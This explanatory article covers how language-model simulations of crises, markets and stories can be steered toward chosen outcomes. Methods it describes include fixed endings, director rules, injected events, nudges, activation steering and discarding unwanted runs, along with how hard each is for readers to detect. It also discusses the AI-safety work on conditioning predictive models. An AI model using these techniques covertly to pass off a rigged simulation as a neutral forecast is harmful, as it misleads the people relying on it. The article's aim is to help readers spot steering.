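# Steering language-model simulations toward chosen outcomes, and what it does to simulated forecasts

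## Simulating the future with a language model

A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given a description of a border crisis, an election or a price rise, it can write out how the situation might develop. Companies use such simulations to guess how customers will react, political campaigns use them to ask invented voters for their views, and armed forces use them to rehearse wars. A simulation often reads like a history of events that have not happened yet, and many readers take it as a forecast. That is sometimes reasonable, but much less so when somebody has pushed the simulation toward a particular ending, on purpose or by accident, and readers can rarely tell from the text whether this has happened.

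### How one starting situation gives many runs

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a "token", which is a word or part of one). Suppose the text so far describes a standoff between two countries and breaks off at "The cabinet voted to". The model might give "negotiate" 70%, "wait" 20% and "mobilise" 10%. Those numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, but the procedure is the same. A program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and asks the model again. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of all these steps:

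$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid s, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $s$ is the starting text and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens that follow it.

Each draw becomes part of the text on which the next draw depends, so small differences grow. If the model draws "mobilise", the next paragraph is probably about troop trains, and by the third page war is far more likely than it would have been after "negotiate". Starting again from the same text may produce a different history. Each history, from the starting situation to an end, is a *run*.

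Users can also change how random the draws are with a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature, the program always picks the most likely token, and the runs are nearly identical. At higher temperatures, unlikely events happen more often. So even in this basic form, how often a war breaks out in the simulations depends on both the model and the chosen settings.

### One narrator, or many agents and a director

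In the simplest kind of simulation, one model narrates everything:

1. The user writes the starting situation: the date, the countries, what each government wants, what has just happened.
2. The model writes the events of the next day or week.
3. The program adds those events to the text and asks for the following week.
4. This goes on until a set date, or until something closes the story, such as a treaty or a war.
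5. A person or a second model reads the run and records how it ended.

This is easy and takes little compute, but one model plays everybody. The model writes the enemy's reply from text that includes the general's secret plan, so the enemy may act as if it knew the plan.

The other main form gives each character its own agent, a language model with a role and a separate memory. Concordia, an open-source software library from Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues based its design on tabletop games like Dungeons & Dragons, where players say what their characters try to do and a "game master" decides what actually happens (*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, 2023). A more general term for the game master is *director*, the program or model that narrates the world, decides the results of actions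 and may intervene.

One of their demonstrations is an election in a small town, where some agents run for mayor and another runs a smear campaign against a candidate. Take a single turn of something like it. Alice, the smearer, has a long-term memory, which is just a growing list of English sentences about everything the agent has experienced. The list soon becomes too long to hand to the model whole. So a set of "components" condenses it: one states what sort of person Alice is, another Alice's current plan, another what Alice has just seen. The program joins these statements together and asks the model what Alice does next. In symbols,

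$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t))$$

where $\mathbf{z}_t$ stands for the components at time $t$, $f^a$ turns them into a prompt, and the sign $\sim$ means that the action $a_t$ is a random draw from the model's probabilities. Perhaps it comes out as "Alice tells the baker that the candidate took bribes".

That is only an attempt. The director now has four questions to settle: what the state of the world is, what event results from the attempt, what each player notices of it, and what it does to the "grounded variables", the quantities that the simulation tracks explicitly, such as money or votes. The event is another random draw,

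$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

this time from the director's own components together with Alice's action. The baker might believe the story. The baker might also laugh and go straight to the candidate. Whatever happens, the director stores the event in its own memory, updates the variables, and sends an observation to every agent in a position to notice. Those observations go into the agents' memories, the components update, and the next turn begins.

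The director therefore has a great deal of power, because it decides whether an agent's proposed action works, whether anybody sees it, and what the agent must give up for it. Some designers take part of this power away from the language model. Concordia lets them write any component as ordinary equations or program logic. *GenWar Sim*, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, connects language models to an established military simulator that determines the outcome of each move with a physics-based calculation. A language model can order a missile launch, for example, but the simulator calculates whether the missile arrives.

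### From counted runs to a probability

Suppose a researcher describes a border crisis and draws 1,000 runs from it. These are *free runs*, meaning that nobody chose an outcome in advance or added anything to favour one. If 40 of them end in war, the researcher reports a 4% chance of war.

Part of the uncertainty in that figure comes from random sampling. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 / 1000}$, or about 0.6 percentage points, so a second batch of 1,000 runs would probably contain somewhere between 28 and 52 wars. The researcher could learn very little about a 4% event from only ten runs, however vivid, because there is about a two-in-three chance that none of them would contain a war.

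More runs can make this sampling error as small as desired. But treating "40 of 1,000 runs" as "a 4% chance" also relies on two unstated assumptions, and more runs don't make either one more likely to be true.

One assumption is that nothing in the set-up steered the runs toward a particular outcome. If the starting text had mentioned "the months before the war", or if one agent had been told to win whatever the consequences, 400 runs might have ended in war instead of 40. The calculation would look just as sound, but the resulting 40% would reflect the set-up more than the crisis. Many things can tilt a simulation like this, and some are hard to notice.

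The other assumption is that the model's frequencies match the world's. This may not hold, because a model's probabilities come from human writing and from the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. Neither is a record of how often standoffs end in war, and people presumably write more about crises that escalated than about those that fizzled out. Forecasters call a source well *calibrated* if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply, so that about one in twenty-five of the events it puts at 4% occur. A single crisis can't show whether a model is calibrated, since the absence of war is consistent with both a 4% and a 0.1% chance of it.

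A simulated forecast is reliable only if the model is calibrated and the starting text is neutral. A loaded starting text gives a wrong answer even with a perfectly calibrated model, and a model that overestimates the chance of war gives a wrong answer even with a neutral text.

In the 2023 Concordia paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to interpret language-model simulations of human populations. They argued that the best evidence comes from comparing a simulation with new data that could not have influenced the model or its design. This standard is hard to meet because language models are trained on so much text. A model that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, has already been trained on many papers about it. Similarly, a model that "predicts" a crisis from ten years ago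 has very likely been trained on accounts of how it ended. A clean test needs events from after the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data end.

They also point out that language models are often sensitive to a prompt's exact wording, and recommend varying the details that shouldn't matter. In the border crisis example, the 4% may depend on the wording of one particular paragraph. A thousand runs spread over fifty versions of the paragraph would be more informative than a thousand runs from one.

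### Steering, and what separates a forecast from a scenario

*Steering* is any design choice, deliberate or not, that makes a particular outcome more likely than it is in free runs. Two ways of reaching a chosen outcome are easy to confuse, but they produce quite different histories.

*Conditioning* means drawing whole runs in proportion to their probability given that the outcome occurs. A crude way to do this is to keep the 40 runs that ended in war and discard the other 960. *Forcing* means intervening in a run to make the outcome occur, however improbable it was at that point. For example, the director might announce on day ten that missiles have hit the capital, even in runs where the two governments signed a treaty on day nine.

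Either way, every remaining run ends in war. The conditioned set contains the different paths to war in the proportions the model gives them, while the forced set may contain many wars that nothing earlier in the run led up to. Neither set is enough to recover the 4% chance of war, which came from counting 40 runs that ended in war and 960 that didn't. That estimate is lost if someone discards the peaceful runs without recording how many there were.

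Forcing has ordinary uses, particularly when the forced event is a cause and the researcher wants to see its effects. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research platform of the same name that uses forcing routinely. A simulated population reacts to an environment, the reactions produce the next environment, and the cycle repeats. At a chosen step, the researcher can change the environment, leave the population and its rules of behaviour alone, and run the altered branch alongside the original. The difference between the branches is the simulated effect of the change, regardless of how likely the change was.

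A *forecast* here means a probability given to an event that can later be checked. A *scenario* is a description of one possible future, with or without a probability. A single run, read as a story, is a scenario. The share of 1,000 unsteered runs in which an event occurs is a forecast, though possibly a bad one. One run that includes a war shows only that the model can get from that beginning to a war, and it doesn't show even that if the director forced the war.

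Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) present the second version of the simulation software Concordia in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*. Its game master can either set key events in advance or let them emerge as the characters interact. They divide users into "Simulationists", who want a realistic projection from starting conditions, "Dramatists", who want a good story, and "Evaluationists", who want a fair test of competing AI systems. Among Simulationists, they distinguish prediction, where only accuracy counts, from simulation as a laboratory for counterfactuals. They think no single configuration can serve all these aims equally well. A reader who sees only the finished run cannot reliably tell which aim it served.

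### Who runs these simulations, and for what

Much of the commercial activity is in market research. Simile, a startup in Palo Alto, raised $200 million at a $2 billion valuation in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers*). Its product is "agentic twins", AI stand-ins for consumers. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of them to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile's manifesto, *The Simulation Company*, lists uses beyond market research, such as rehearsing earnings calls, modelling the outcomes of lawsuits and testing policy changes.

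Its rival Aaru builds populations from public records and licensed data such as anonymised transactions. Aaru's *How a simulation works* gives the example of a grocery chain that defines three audiences of 10,000 agents each and asks them at what price they would still try its store brand. The agents treat any hypothetical in a question as a condition of the simulation. *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Aaru's simulation of the nearly two million voters in New York's mayoral primary, which the company says came within 2,000 votes of the final count. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) covers political campaigns that are starting to use focus groups of synthetic voters.

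The percentages from such work are usually a different kind of number from the 4% above. For example, MatrAIx, a project with organisers at Harvard and MIT, found in a simulation that 61% of people would still buy a pack of Coca-Cola after a $2 price rise, according to The Blaze's *Harvard researchers just found out the dark truth* (2026). That figure is a share of *agents*, used to estimate a share of shoppers, rather than the probability of an event. To estimate the chance that sales fall by half, someone would have to simulate the whole population many times, under varying conditions, and count the *runs* in which they did.

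Crowds are easier to simulate than individuals because personal quirks tend to cancel out across many people. Aaru says it cannot predict what a particular person will do next, and Roytburg reports that the company tried to simulate Donald Trump and Jerome Powell but could not predict them accurately, even with decades of their public statements. This makes it harder to estimate the probability of war, because crises often depend on the decisions of individual leaders like these.

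*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is meant for testing websites, apps and chatbots on varied simulated users before real people use them. It assembles 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every human being, with up to 1,290 attributes each. A record is only a description until someone pairs it with a model, and the paper reports just 18,189 evaluation trials, on eight tasks. It also warns that fluent or plausible answers do not establish that a simulated user behaves like a person.

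SocioVerse2 comes closer to strict forecasting. Zhang and colleagues use simulated households and firms to estimate two economic indices, consumer confidence and the purchasing managers' index, for dates after the model's knowledge cutoff. Anyone can check the estimates against official figures.

Military users mostly want to explore. The US Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in a wargame in March 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force debuts operational AI wargame system*). The service presents it as a way to connect existing models and data and speed up analysis, with human judgment still at the centre. This is less ambitious than having language models play the two sides, but the Air Force plans to go further. In late 2025 it asked industry for AI agents that could represent "every entity" in a game. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs its studies and analysis, said that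 it would apply AI tools to both the American side and the adversary, and suggested building personas of commanders (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*).

Johns Hopkins APL has set up a GenWar Lab to bring language models into wargames and tabletop exercises. The lab plans to use AI agents as staff advisers to the human players or as enemy leaders, according to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025). Others have already used AI in place of human players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute.

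## How a simulation is pushed toward a chosen outcome

In the border crisis described earlier, 40 of 1,000 free runs ended in war. A designer who wants more wars can intervene before, during or after a run. At least seven methods exist, and they differ widely in how strongly they affect the outcome and how much evidence of steering they leave in the text. Several come from games and interactive fiction, where designers steer the story for the player's benefit, and they work the same way on a simulated crisis.

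### Writing the ending first

The simplest method is to tell the model how the simulation ends. A model asked for "the six months that led to the war of 3 June" will write six months that lead to a war. Because the ending is in the prompt, it affects every word of the run.

Today, a user can steer a simulation toward a chosen outcome with one line in a prompt. Older models needed an added mechanism, because they generate each token only from the text before it. *Future Sight* (Zimmerman, Sahu and Vechtomova, 2022) added one to GPT-2, a small early language model. The user writes a sentence describing a later event and states how many sentences away it is. A second model, BERT, turns both into a list of numbers, which the program adds to the context GPT-2 uses to pick each word, as if the event had already happened. In training, the model received the openings of about 290,000 stories from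 a Reddit writing forum, each with a distinctive sentence from later in the story, and learned to reproduce the text. The user could also change the future event halfway through, and the story would start to move toward the new one.

Six people then read continuations and tried to spot the steering. Some continuations were steered toward a sentence that came later in the original story, some were steered toward "The swamp creatures were relentless in their siege", and some came from ordinary GPT-2 without steering. The readers caught 56% of the continuations steered toward the swamp sentence, and when they said a continuation was of this kind, they were right 91% of the time. They recognised the steering in 44% of the continuations steered toward the story's own later sentence, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

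Those readers knew that some of the texts were steered, and they could see a future sentence while they judged. Someone reading a crisis simulation usually has neither advantage. Current models also write much smoother transitions than GPT-2, so steering is presumably harder to spot now. The pattern is a problem for forecasting because plausible endings are the ones people mistake for predictions, and the text leading up to an ending can be fluent however improbable that ending was.

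### Giving agents goals and temperaments

In a simulation with separate agents, the designer can leave the ending open and steer the outcome by changing the agents' descriptions. An agent's description goes into the prompt every time the agent acts, so even a slight change in temperament applies on every turn. This can change the outcome without making any single decision look strange. Suppose a general has a 5% chance each week of ordering mobilisation. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one such order over twelve weeks is 46%. If a bolder description raises the weekly chance to 10%, the twelve-week chance rises to 72%.

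In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used a lottery to measure how a short personality description changes agents' choices. Forty agents running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and an even chance of winning a prize that varied in size. An agent indifferent to risk would start gambling once the prize passed 100. With no personality added, the agents switched at about 125, which is mildly cautious, as people tend to be. Describing them as "barely risky" changed nothing, but "slightly risky" made them gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25 tokens, giving up a certain 50 for a bet worth 10 to 12 on average.

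A designer who gives a simulated general a "slightly" risk-tolerant profile may get a reckless one, and the effects of other kinds of prompt are no easier to predict. When Fan and colleagues showed the agents worked examples, the switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens however many of the examples were risky choices. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the agents more cautious, and they switched at around 140 tokens. Yet in a different game, where an agent accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens, worked examples moved the lowest acceptable offer fairly smoothly between 10 and 40.

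A goal such as "win the election" goes further than a temperament because it names a result. The size of a goal's effect depends on the goal and the model, and experiments have measured it directly. Whether the prompt gives a goal or a temperament, a reader sees a character behaving consistently and can't tell whether the behaviour came from the model, a real person's record, or a word in the prompt. Publishing the prompts would settle this. Some dispositions do belong in the prompt, because if the real general is reckless, a simulation with a neutral one is wrong in the other direction.

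### A director that enforces the plot

The director rules on what happens, so it can steer without touching the characters at all. He, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *EVOSPARK*, built a storytelling system in which the user sets how tightly the director holds the plot. There are three settings:

- With *detailed planning*, the system first writes a tree of events, and the director guides the characters through it step by step.
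- With *sequential planning*, it writes only a list of milestones. The characters have to reach them but improvise in between.
- With *free emergence*, there is a world and a cast but no plot. The director still guides how characters interact.

In a simulated border crisis that ends in war, a detailed plan might specify an attack on a convoy, a minister's resignation, a failed phone call and the war itself. A sequential plan might contain only an ultimatum and the war. Free emergence would start with only two governments and a border.

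Story quality varied more under free emergence, which He and colleagues attribute to the director intervening less. Their system also has a component that updates each character's personality and relationships after events. Its benefit grew as stories got longer, but it grew least under detailed planning, and they think the rigid plot damped social change. This second finding matters more for studying a society because, if they are right, a tight plan mutes the characters' reactions along the way as well as fixing the ending.

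This evidence is indirect, because language models scored the stories for quality and nobody counted how often each kind of ending occurred. One of the scores for free stories rewards escalating conflict and penalises stagnation. That makes sense for epic fantasy, but a team that used such a score to tune a crisis simulator would bias it toward escalation.

A director can also steer a simulation toward a dramatic arc without naming any outcome. *Directorial Mode*, a documentation page for the simulation software Timepoint, describes a setting that plans every run in five acts. It assigns each step a target level of tension, from 0.2 to 0.4 in the opening up to between 0.8 and 1.0 in the climax, which falls between 50% and 70% of the way through. A detective, for example, finds the vital clue when tension peaks. The page lists realistic simulation among the uses the mode is "not ideal for",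 which is good advice because any crisis run this way will peak just past the middle and calm down by the end.

#### What control costs, in numbers

In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026) compared three directors on the same story, a version of Little Red Riding Hood in which the player is the hunter and has to save the girl and her grandmother from the wolf. GPT-5 mini played the hunter. The program stores the world as a set of facts, such as the wolf being alive or being in the forest, and every action has preconditions. If the hunter shoots the wolf too early, the preconditions for the remaining events can no longer be met and the story stops.

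The *open* director accepts almost anything the hunter tries, invents new actions where necessary, and occasionally sets off a random event. The *repairing* director does the same until the story reaches a dead end. Then a language model suggests plausible next events, and the program tries out chains of them with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more effort on branches that have scored well so far. A branch scores 1 if some continuation from it reaches the story's goal and 0 otherwise. The director inserts the best chain into the story. The third version has no central plot, and the other characters each act once a turn from their own motives.

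| | Open | Repairing | Autonomous characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency (share of the hunter's proposals applied unchanged) | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| System control (how far events outside the hunter's actions drive the story) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Author intent (how much of the written story survives) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness (whether the story keeps working and finishes) | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

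Each column shows averages over 100 sessions. The share of stories that reached the goal rose from 52% with the open director to 80% with the repairing one, but the share of the hunter's proposals that were accepted fell. With autonomous characters, almost none of the written plot took place (0.04). That score is a little too low, since it counts only what the author wrote in advance, and an improvised event lowers it even if it suits the story perfectly. The high "control" figure in the same column includes whatever the wolf and the grandmother decide to do, so it doesn't mean that anyone was aiming at a result.

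If the completion rate is read as a forecast, the chance that the story reaches its proper end is 52% or 80% depending on which director is used, even though the world and the hunter are the same. The repair scores a chain of events only by whether it can reach the goal, not by how probable it is. But a language model proposed each event as a plausible next step, so the inserted passage may well read naturally.

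There is some case for repairing the story, because a world would continue after a wolf died, and a dead end of this kind is a fault in the program rather than a possible future. But getting a stalled story moving again is separate from choosing where it goes next. This director does both, since it repairs the story only with chains that lead toward the author's goal.

A companion paper, *Analysing the Narrative Paradox through Formal Models and Properties in Interactive Narrative* (Clerc, Sallak and colleagues, 2026), compares a permissive director with two stricter ones. The scripted director ignores any proposal missing from the script. The blocking director also looks a step ahead and refuses actions that would lead to a dead end. The system started 33% of all events under the permissive director, 48% under the scripted one and 83% under the blocking one. The completion rate was 41% under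 the permissive director and 88% under the scripted one. Clerc and colleagues give no completion rate for the blocking director because the rules guarantee the maximum, so the figure would carry no information about the hunter.

Both studies used a simulated player and a single fairy tale, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other settings. Readers probably won't notice the steering elsewhere either, because the story leaves out blocked actions and shows only the events that replaced them. A log of who started each event would reveal the steering, since a run in which the director started 83% of the events is clearly controlled by the director.

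### Dropping events into a run

MiroFish is an open-source program that its developers advertise as an engine for "predicting anything". The user uploads material such as news reports or a draft policy and asks a question in ordinary language. The program identifies the people and organisations involved, creates agents with personalities and memories, lets them interact on two simulated platforms, and writes a prediction report. Mint's *What if thousands of AIs could predict the next market crash?* lists uses such as gauging how investors will respond to news and testing public reaction to a policy before it is announced. People have also used it to write the lost ending of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

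The user can intervene while the agents interact. In a description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *MiroFish* page, the developers invite users to inject variables "from a 'God's-eye view'" to deduce future trajectories precisely. For example, someone simulating a bank's customers could start a rumour on the fifth day that the bank is short of cash. This changes only the state of the simulated world, at a moment the user picks, and leaves the characters and the model as they were.

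This is the simplest form of forcing. Unlike SocioVerse2, MiroFish has no branch without the intervention in its published workflow, which goes straight from simulation to report. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the panic the rumour caused and how much would have happened anyway. The run also doesn't measure how likely the rumour was to begin with.

How strongly an injected event steers the simulation depends mostly on how close the event is to the outcome. Customers can easily ignore a vague rumour, but they can hardly ignore an announcement that the bank has stopped paying out, so a user who injects one has more or less decided the outcome. An injected event is visible in the text but looks like any other event. Good logging helps to distinguish it. A simulator from the United Nations University streams a live log in 13 colour-coded categories, which separate what the agents did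 from what the game master narrated. An operator watching that log could pick out an injected event, though a summary written afterwards might easily omit the distinction.

### Nudging a run back on topic

Simulations with many agents often break down. In *AgentDynEx*, Ma, Sahni and colleagues (2025) ran four everyday scenarios seven times each, and only 6 of the 28 runs finished properly. In one scenario, a professor never announced the homework, so the students kept waiting. In another, agents who were supposed to plan a surprise party saw a bird and talked about it for the rest of the run.

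The remedy is the *nudge*. Before the run, the user writes down milestones (the first homework falls due, then the second) and failure conditions. Every 60 seconds a language model checks the logs, and if the run has stalled, it may move an agent to another place or have an agent say something. The program writes the move or remark into the simulation's record as an ordinary event, and nearby agents observe it and react as they would to any other. For example, a nudge can have the professor remind the class about the homework, but it doesn't dictate how the students respond.

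Ma and colleagues claim that nudges keep a run going without deciding its outcome. In case studies with five teaching assistants, the system issued 17 automatic nudges. Twelve moved a run toward its next milestone and five had no effect. The researchers report that none changed a run's outcome. They also found no significant loss of "notable dynamics", meaning behaviour that fits the characters but that nobody told them to produce.

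The claim holds only partly, because what counts as a nudge depends on the milestones. A homework deadline arrives whatever the students do, so a reminder about it favours no particular response. But the paper's examples also include dating, proposal and marriage, as milestones in a simulation of a marriage. The couple could decline any of these, so a system that steps in whenever they fail to reach the next one makes a wedding more likely. In a border crisis, "the two sides hold talks" would be the same sort of milestone. According to the abstract, the system intervenes when a run starts to "deviate from intended outcomes".

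The evidence doesn't rule out an effect either. Testing whether a nudge changed a result would require running the same situation many times with and without it, then comparing the endings. The evaluation ran each of its seven scenarios once per condition, and three of the authors judged whether each completed milestone contained at least one notable dynamic. This design can show that agents still did surprising things, but not that the mix of endings stayed the same.

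Runs with an improved set-up reached an average of 1.14 out of five milestones with no nudging, 2.71 with automatic nudges and 4.86 when a person did the nudging. Ma and colleagues attribute the human operator's advantage to people being better at noticing slow drift, but they concede that a person also has intentions and can easily start pushing toward a chosen outcome. In a simulation of friends planning a trip, the automatic system kept pressing them to choose a destination while they were trying to settle the budget, whereas the human operator let them finish.

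Choosing which agent speaks next can influence a simulation, even if the agents are not told what to say. In *SocialFiVis* (2026), a system for simulating investors on social media, a coordinator picks the next speaker but writes nothing itself. Its designers say that this avoids interfering with the agents' behaviour, but every post becomes part of what later agents read. If the coordinator calls on a pessimist first, the optimists will be replying to a pessimistic post.

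### Adjusting the model from inside

In the other half of the lottery experiment, Fan and colleagues kept the prompts the same and altered the model's internal workings. Llama 3.3 70B processes text in 80 layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next, and the researchers edited that list as it moved through the model.

They did it in two ways. One uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small separate network that breaks the list down into "features", 65,536 of them here, each with a rough description in English. The researchers turned up two features related to risk, rebuilt the list and let the remaining layers carry on. The alternative is a *probe*, a simple classifier that they trained to tell, from the numbers alone, whether the model was about to gamble or play safe. The probe yields a direction, and steering means adding a multiple of it:

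$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda \hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of numbers at one layer, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the direction of risk-seeking, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A negative $\lambda$ makes the agent more cautious.

These methods allowed gradual adjustment, whereas the word "slightly" had an all-or-nothing effect. Turning the risk features up moderately lowered the switching point from about 125 tokens to 75, and turning them up further lowered it to between 65 and 70. With the probe, the researchers could set it almost anywhere between 30 and 200 tokens, missing their target by about 2 tokens on average. Pushing the model too far makes it produce nonsense, however, and because features overlap, boosting one can activate others. Agents with boosted creativity features also did slightly worse than unmodified ones at listing uses for a brick. All these tests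 involved single agents making isolated choices, so it is unclear how such changes would affect a long simulation with many characters.

A reader has almost no way to detect this steering. Even when published in full, the prompts look neutral, and the transcript shows a person who happens to like a gamble. Someone with access to the model's internals could detect it, because the boosted feature rose to the top of the list of active features, where it had not appeared in unsteered runs. Steering a model this way requires the same access, so in practice it can be done by the company that makes the model or, if the model is open, by anyone who downloads it.

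### Keeping only the wanted runs

In the last method, the designer generates runs without intervening and keeps only those with the wanted ending. This is the crude form of conditioning, and it takes many runs when the outcome is rare. If 4% of runs end in war, getting 40 wars takes about 1,000 runs. At 0.1%, it would take about 40,000, which is one reason people force the outcome instead.

Most selection in practice is looser than that. In *Narrative Gold Digging*, Lessard, Friedrich and colleagues worked on "story sifting", which means searching the events of a social simulation for stretches likely to make an interesting story. Timepoint's directorial mode selects as well as steers. It produces several paths, three by default, and ranks them partly by how well they complete the five acts and match the planned tension. WorldFork, a tool for simulating branching timelines, explores plausible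 branches, then scores and compares their endings. Its developers liken it to a Monte Carlo tree search of the real world. If it does search that way, it explores high-scoring branches more, so the number of branches that end in war doesn't indicate how often war would happen.

Selection can also happen by accident. Researchers naturally set aside runs that crashed or ran out of time, and Ma and colleagues would have lost 22 of their first 28 that way. This doesn't bias the estimate if runs are equally likely to finish whatever their ending. Suppose instead that wars end sooner than negotiations, so that 90% of the war runs finish before the time limit but only half of the peaceful ones do. Of the original 1,000 runs, 36 wars and 480 peaceful endings remain, which raises the estimated chance of war from 4% to 7%.

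Discarding runs to get a chosen outcome can be detected from a record of how many runs were discarded and why, if anyone kept one. Close reading of the surviving runs won't reveal it, because nothing inside them is out of place.

### Strength and visibility compared

None of these studies compares all seven methods on one scale, so the order below, from strongest to weakest, is a judgment based on how each method works. A determined user could make several of them strong enough to rank higher.

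| Method | When it acts | How strongly it can push | What a reader of the run can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the wanted runs | After the runs end | Completely, provided the outcome sometimes occurs freely | Nothing; only the count of discarded runs shows it |
| A director that enforces milestones, blocks actions or repairs dead ends | On any turn | Completely, if the rules guarantee the outcome | Little in the story; more in a log that marks who started each event |
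| Writing the ending first | Before the run | Strongly, with a capable model | An ending that doesn't fit; rarely one that does |
| Injecting an event | At a moment the user picks | The event is certain; the rest depends on how close it lies to the outcome | The event, but not where it came from |
| Adjusting internal features | At every token | Over a wide range, in fine steps, until the text turns to nonsense | Nothing, without access to the model's internals |
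| Goals and temperaments | Every time the agent acts | Anywhere from no effect to an extreme one, and hard to predict from the wording | A consistent character; the cause is in the prompts |
| Nudges | When a run stalls or drifts | Weakly, unless a milestone is itself an outcome | A remark or a move that looks ordinary |

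## First view: fixing the outcome is a legitimate conditional question

A planner who asks for twenty simulated crises that all end in war may not care how likely war is. The planner may instead want to know how a war would start if there were one, and some answers to that question are better than others, just as some estimates of the likelihood of war are. On this view, fixing the ending of a simulation is a way to ask a model that question. If the model predicts well, the runs give information about how the outcome would come about, even though the planner chose the outcome beforehand.

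The fullest case for this view comes from AI safety research, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines how people could safely get useful work out of very capable language models, for example by having a model predict what human researchers would write under better conditions. Several forum posts from 2022 had already worked out parts of the argument. The reasoning applies to any simulation whose ending someone has chosen, including wargames and market research, though these were not the paper's subject.

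### Reasoning backwards from an observation

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The model's "camera" is the whole process by which events lead people to write and some of that writing enters the training data. To predict the writing well, a model needs some picture of the events behind it. A prompt works like a piece of footage. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have produced it and continues from those. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, had already described such models as "multiverse generators". Each branch of the multiverse is a possibility according to the model's picture of the world, so the branches will be poor if that picture is.

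We can also infer earlier events from a later outcome. If somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly in the ground yesterday. Similarly, if war breaks out on 3 June, armies were probably moving ammunition in May, so a model that conditions on the war should include ammunition trains in its account of May.

A model's inferences depend on the information it has. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information might infer that he wanted to be near family, while one whose training data mention that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there was an earthquake.

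Likelihood alone determines which explanation of the fixed outcome a simulation should produce. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) gives the example of a request for a lot of paperclips, which should produce somebody buying them from a shop, not a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Jose also imagines a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike. A strong model would allow for how society had changed by then and how early communications might fail before the impact.

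All this assumes that the model is a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues think that is plausible for language models that have had only their main training, but they also list alternative descriptions, such as a loose collection of heuristics. They are less sure about models trained further to be assistants, which most simulations use.

### A crisis with two routes to war

The rule for conditioning is Bayes' theorem applied to runs:

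$$p(\text{run} \mid \text{outcome}) = \frac{p(\text{run}) \; p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{run})}{p(\text{outcome})}$$

The probability of a run given the outcome is its probability when nobody steers, multiplied by the chance that the outcome occurs in that run and divided by the overall probability of the outcome. For a finished run, that chance is either 1 or 0. Conditioning on war therefore drops every peaceful run and multiplies the probability of every run with a war by the same factor, which is 25 if war has a 4% probability. A war that was twice as probable as another before conditioning is still twice as probable afterward.

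The rule works for groups of runs too. Suppose the border crisis can take two routes. On route A, with probability 0.2, the governments break off talks, and war follows 15% of the time. On route B, with probability 0.8, they keep talking, and war follows 1.25% of the time. The overall probability of war is

$$0.2 \times 0.15 + 0.8 \times 0.0125 = 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04$$

and, given war, the probability that the crisis took route A is $0.03 / 0.04$, or 75%.

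Now suppose a director lets each run find its own route and then forces a war at the end. In 1,000 runs:

| | Route A (talks collapse) | Route B (talks continue) | Share on route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All free runs | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Free runs that end in war | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Wars when a director forces one in every run | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Forcing the outcome misrepresents how wars start as well as how likely they are. Of the 1,000 forced wars, 960 take place in runs that would have ended peacefully. Most of the forced wars break out while diplomats are still talking, whereas without forcing, three out of four wars follow a collapse of the talks.

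Forcing the outcome also hides the warning signs. In the free runs, a collapse of the talks raises the chance of war from 4% to 15%. An analyst could recover this from conditioned runs, because route A, where the talks collapse, is 3.75 times as common among them as among free runs. But route A makes up 20% of both forced and free runs, which wrongly suggests that a collapse doesn't affect the chance of war. Forcing loses this information because causing a war, unlike learning of one, gives no evidence about what came before it. Forced runs get the routes right only if war is equally likely on each of them, in which case knowing the route doesn't help predict war.

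Conditioning therefore has to start at the beginning of a run. At each step, it changes the probability of the next token in proportion to what that token does to the chance of war:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, \text{war}) = p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \times \frac{p(\text{war} \mid x_{<i}, x_i)}{p(\text{war} \mid x_{<i})}$$

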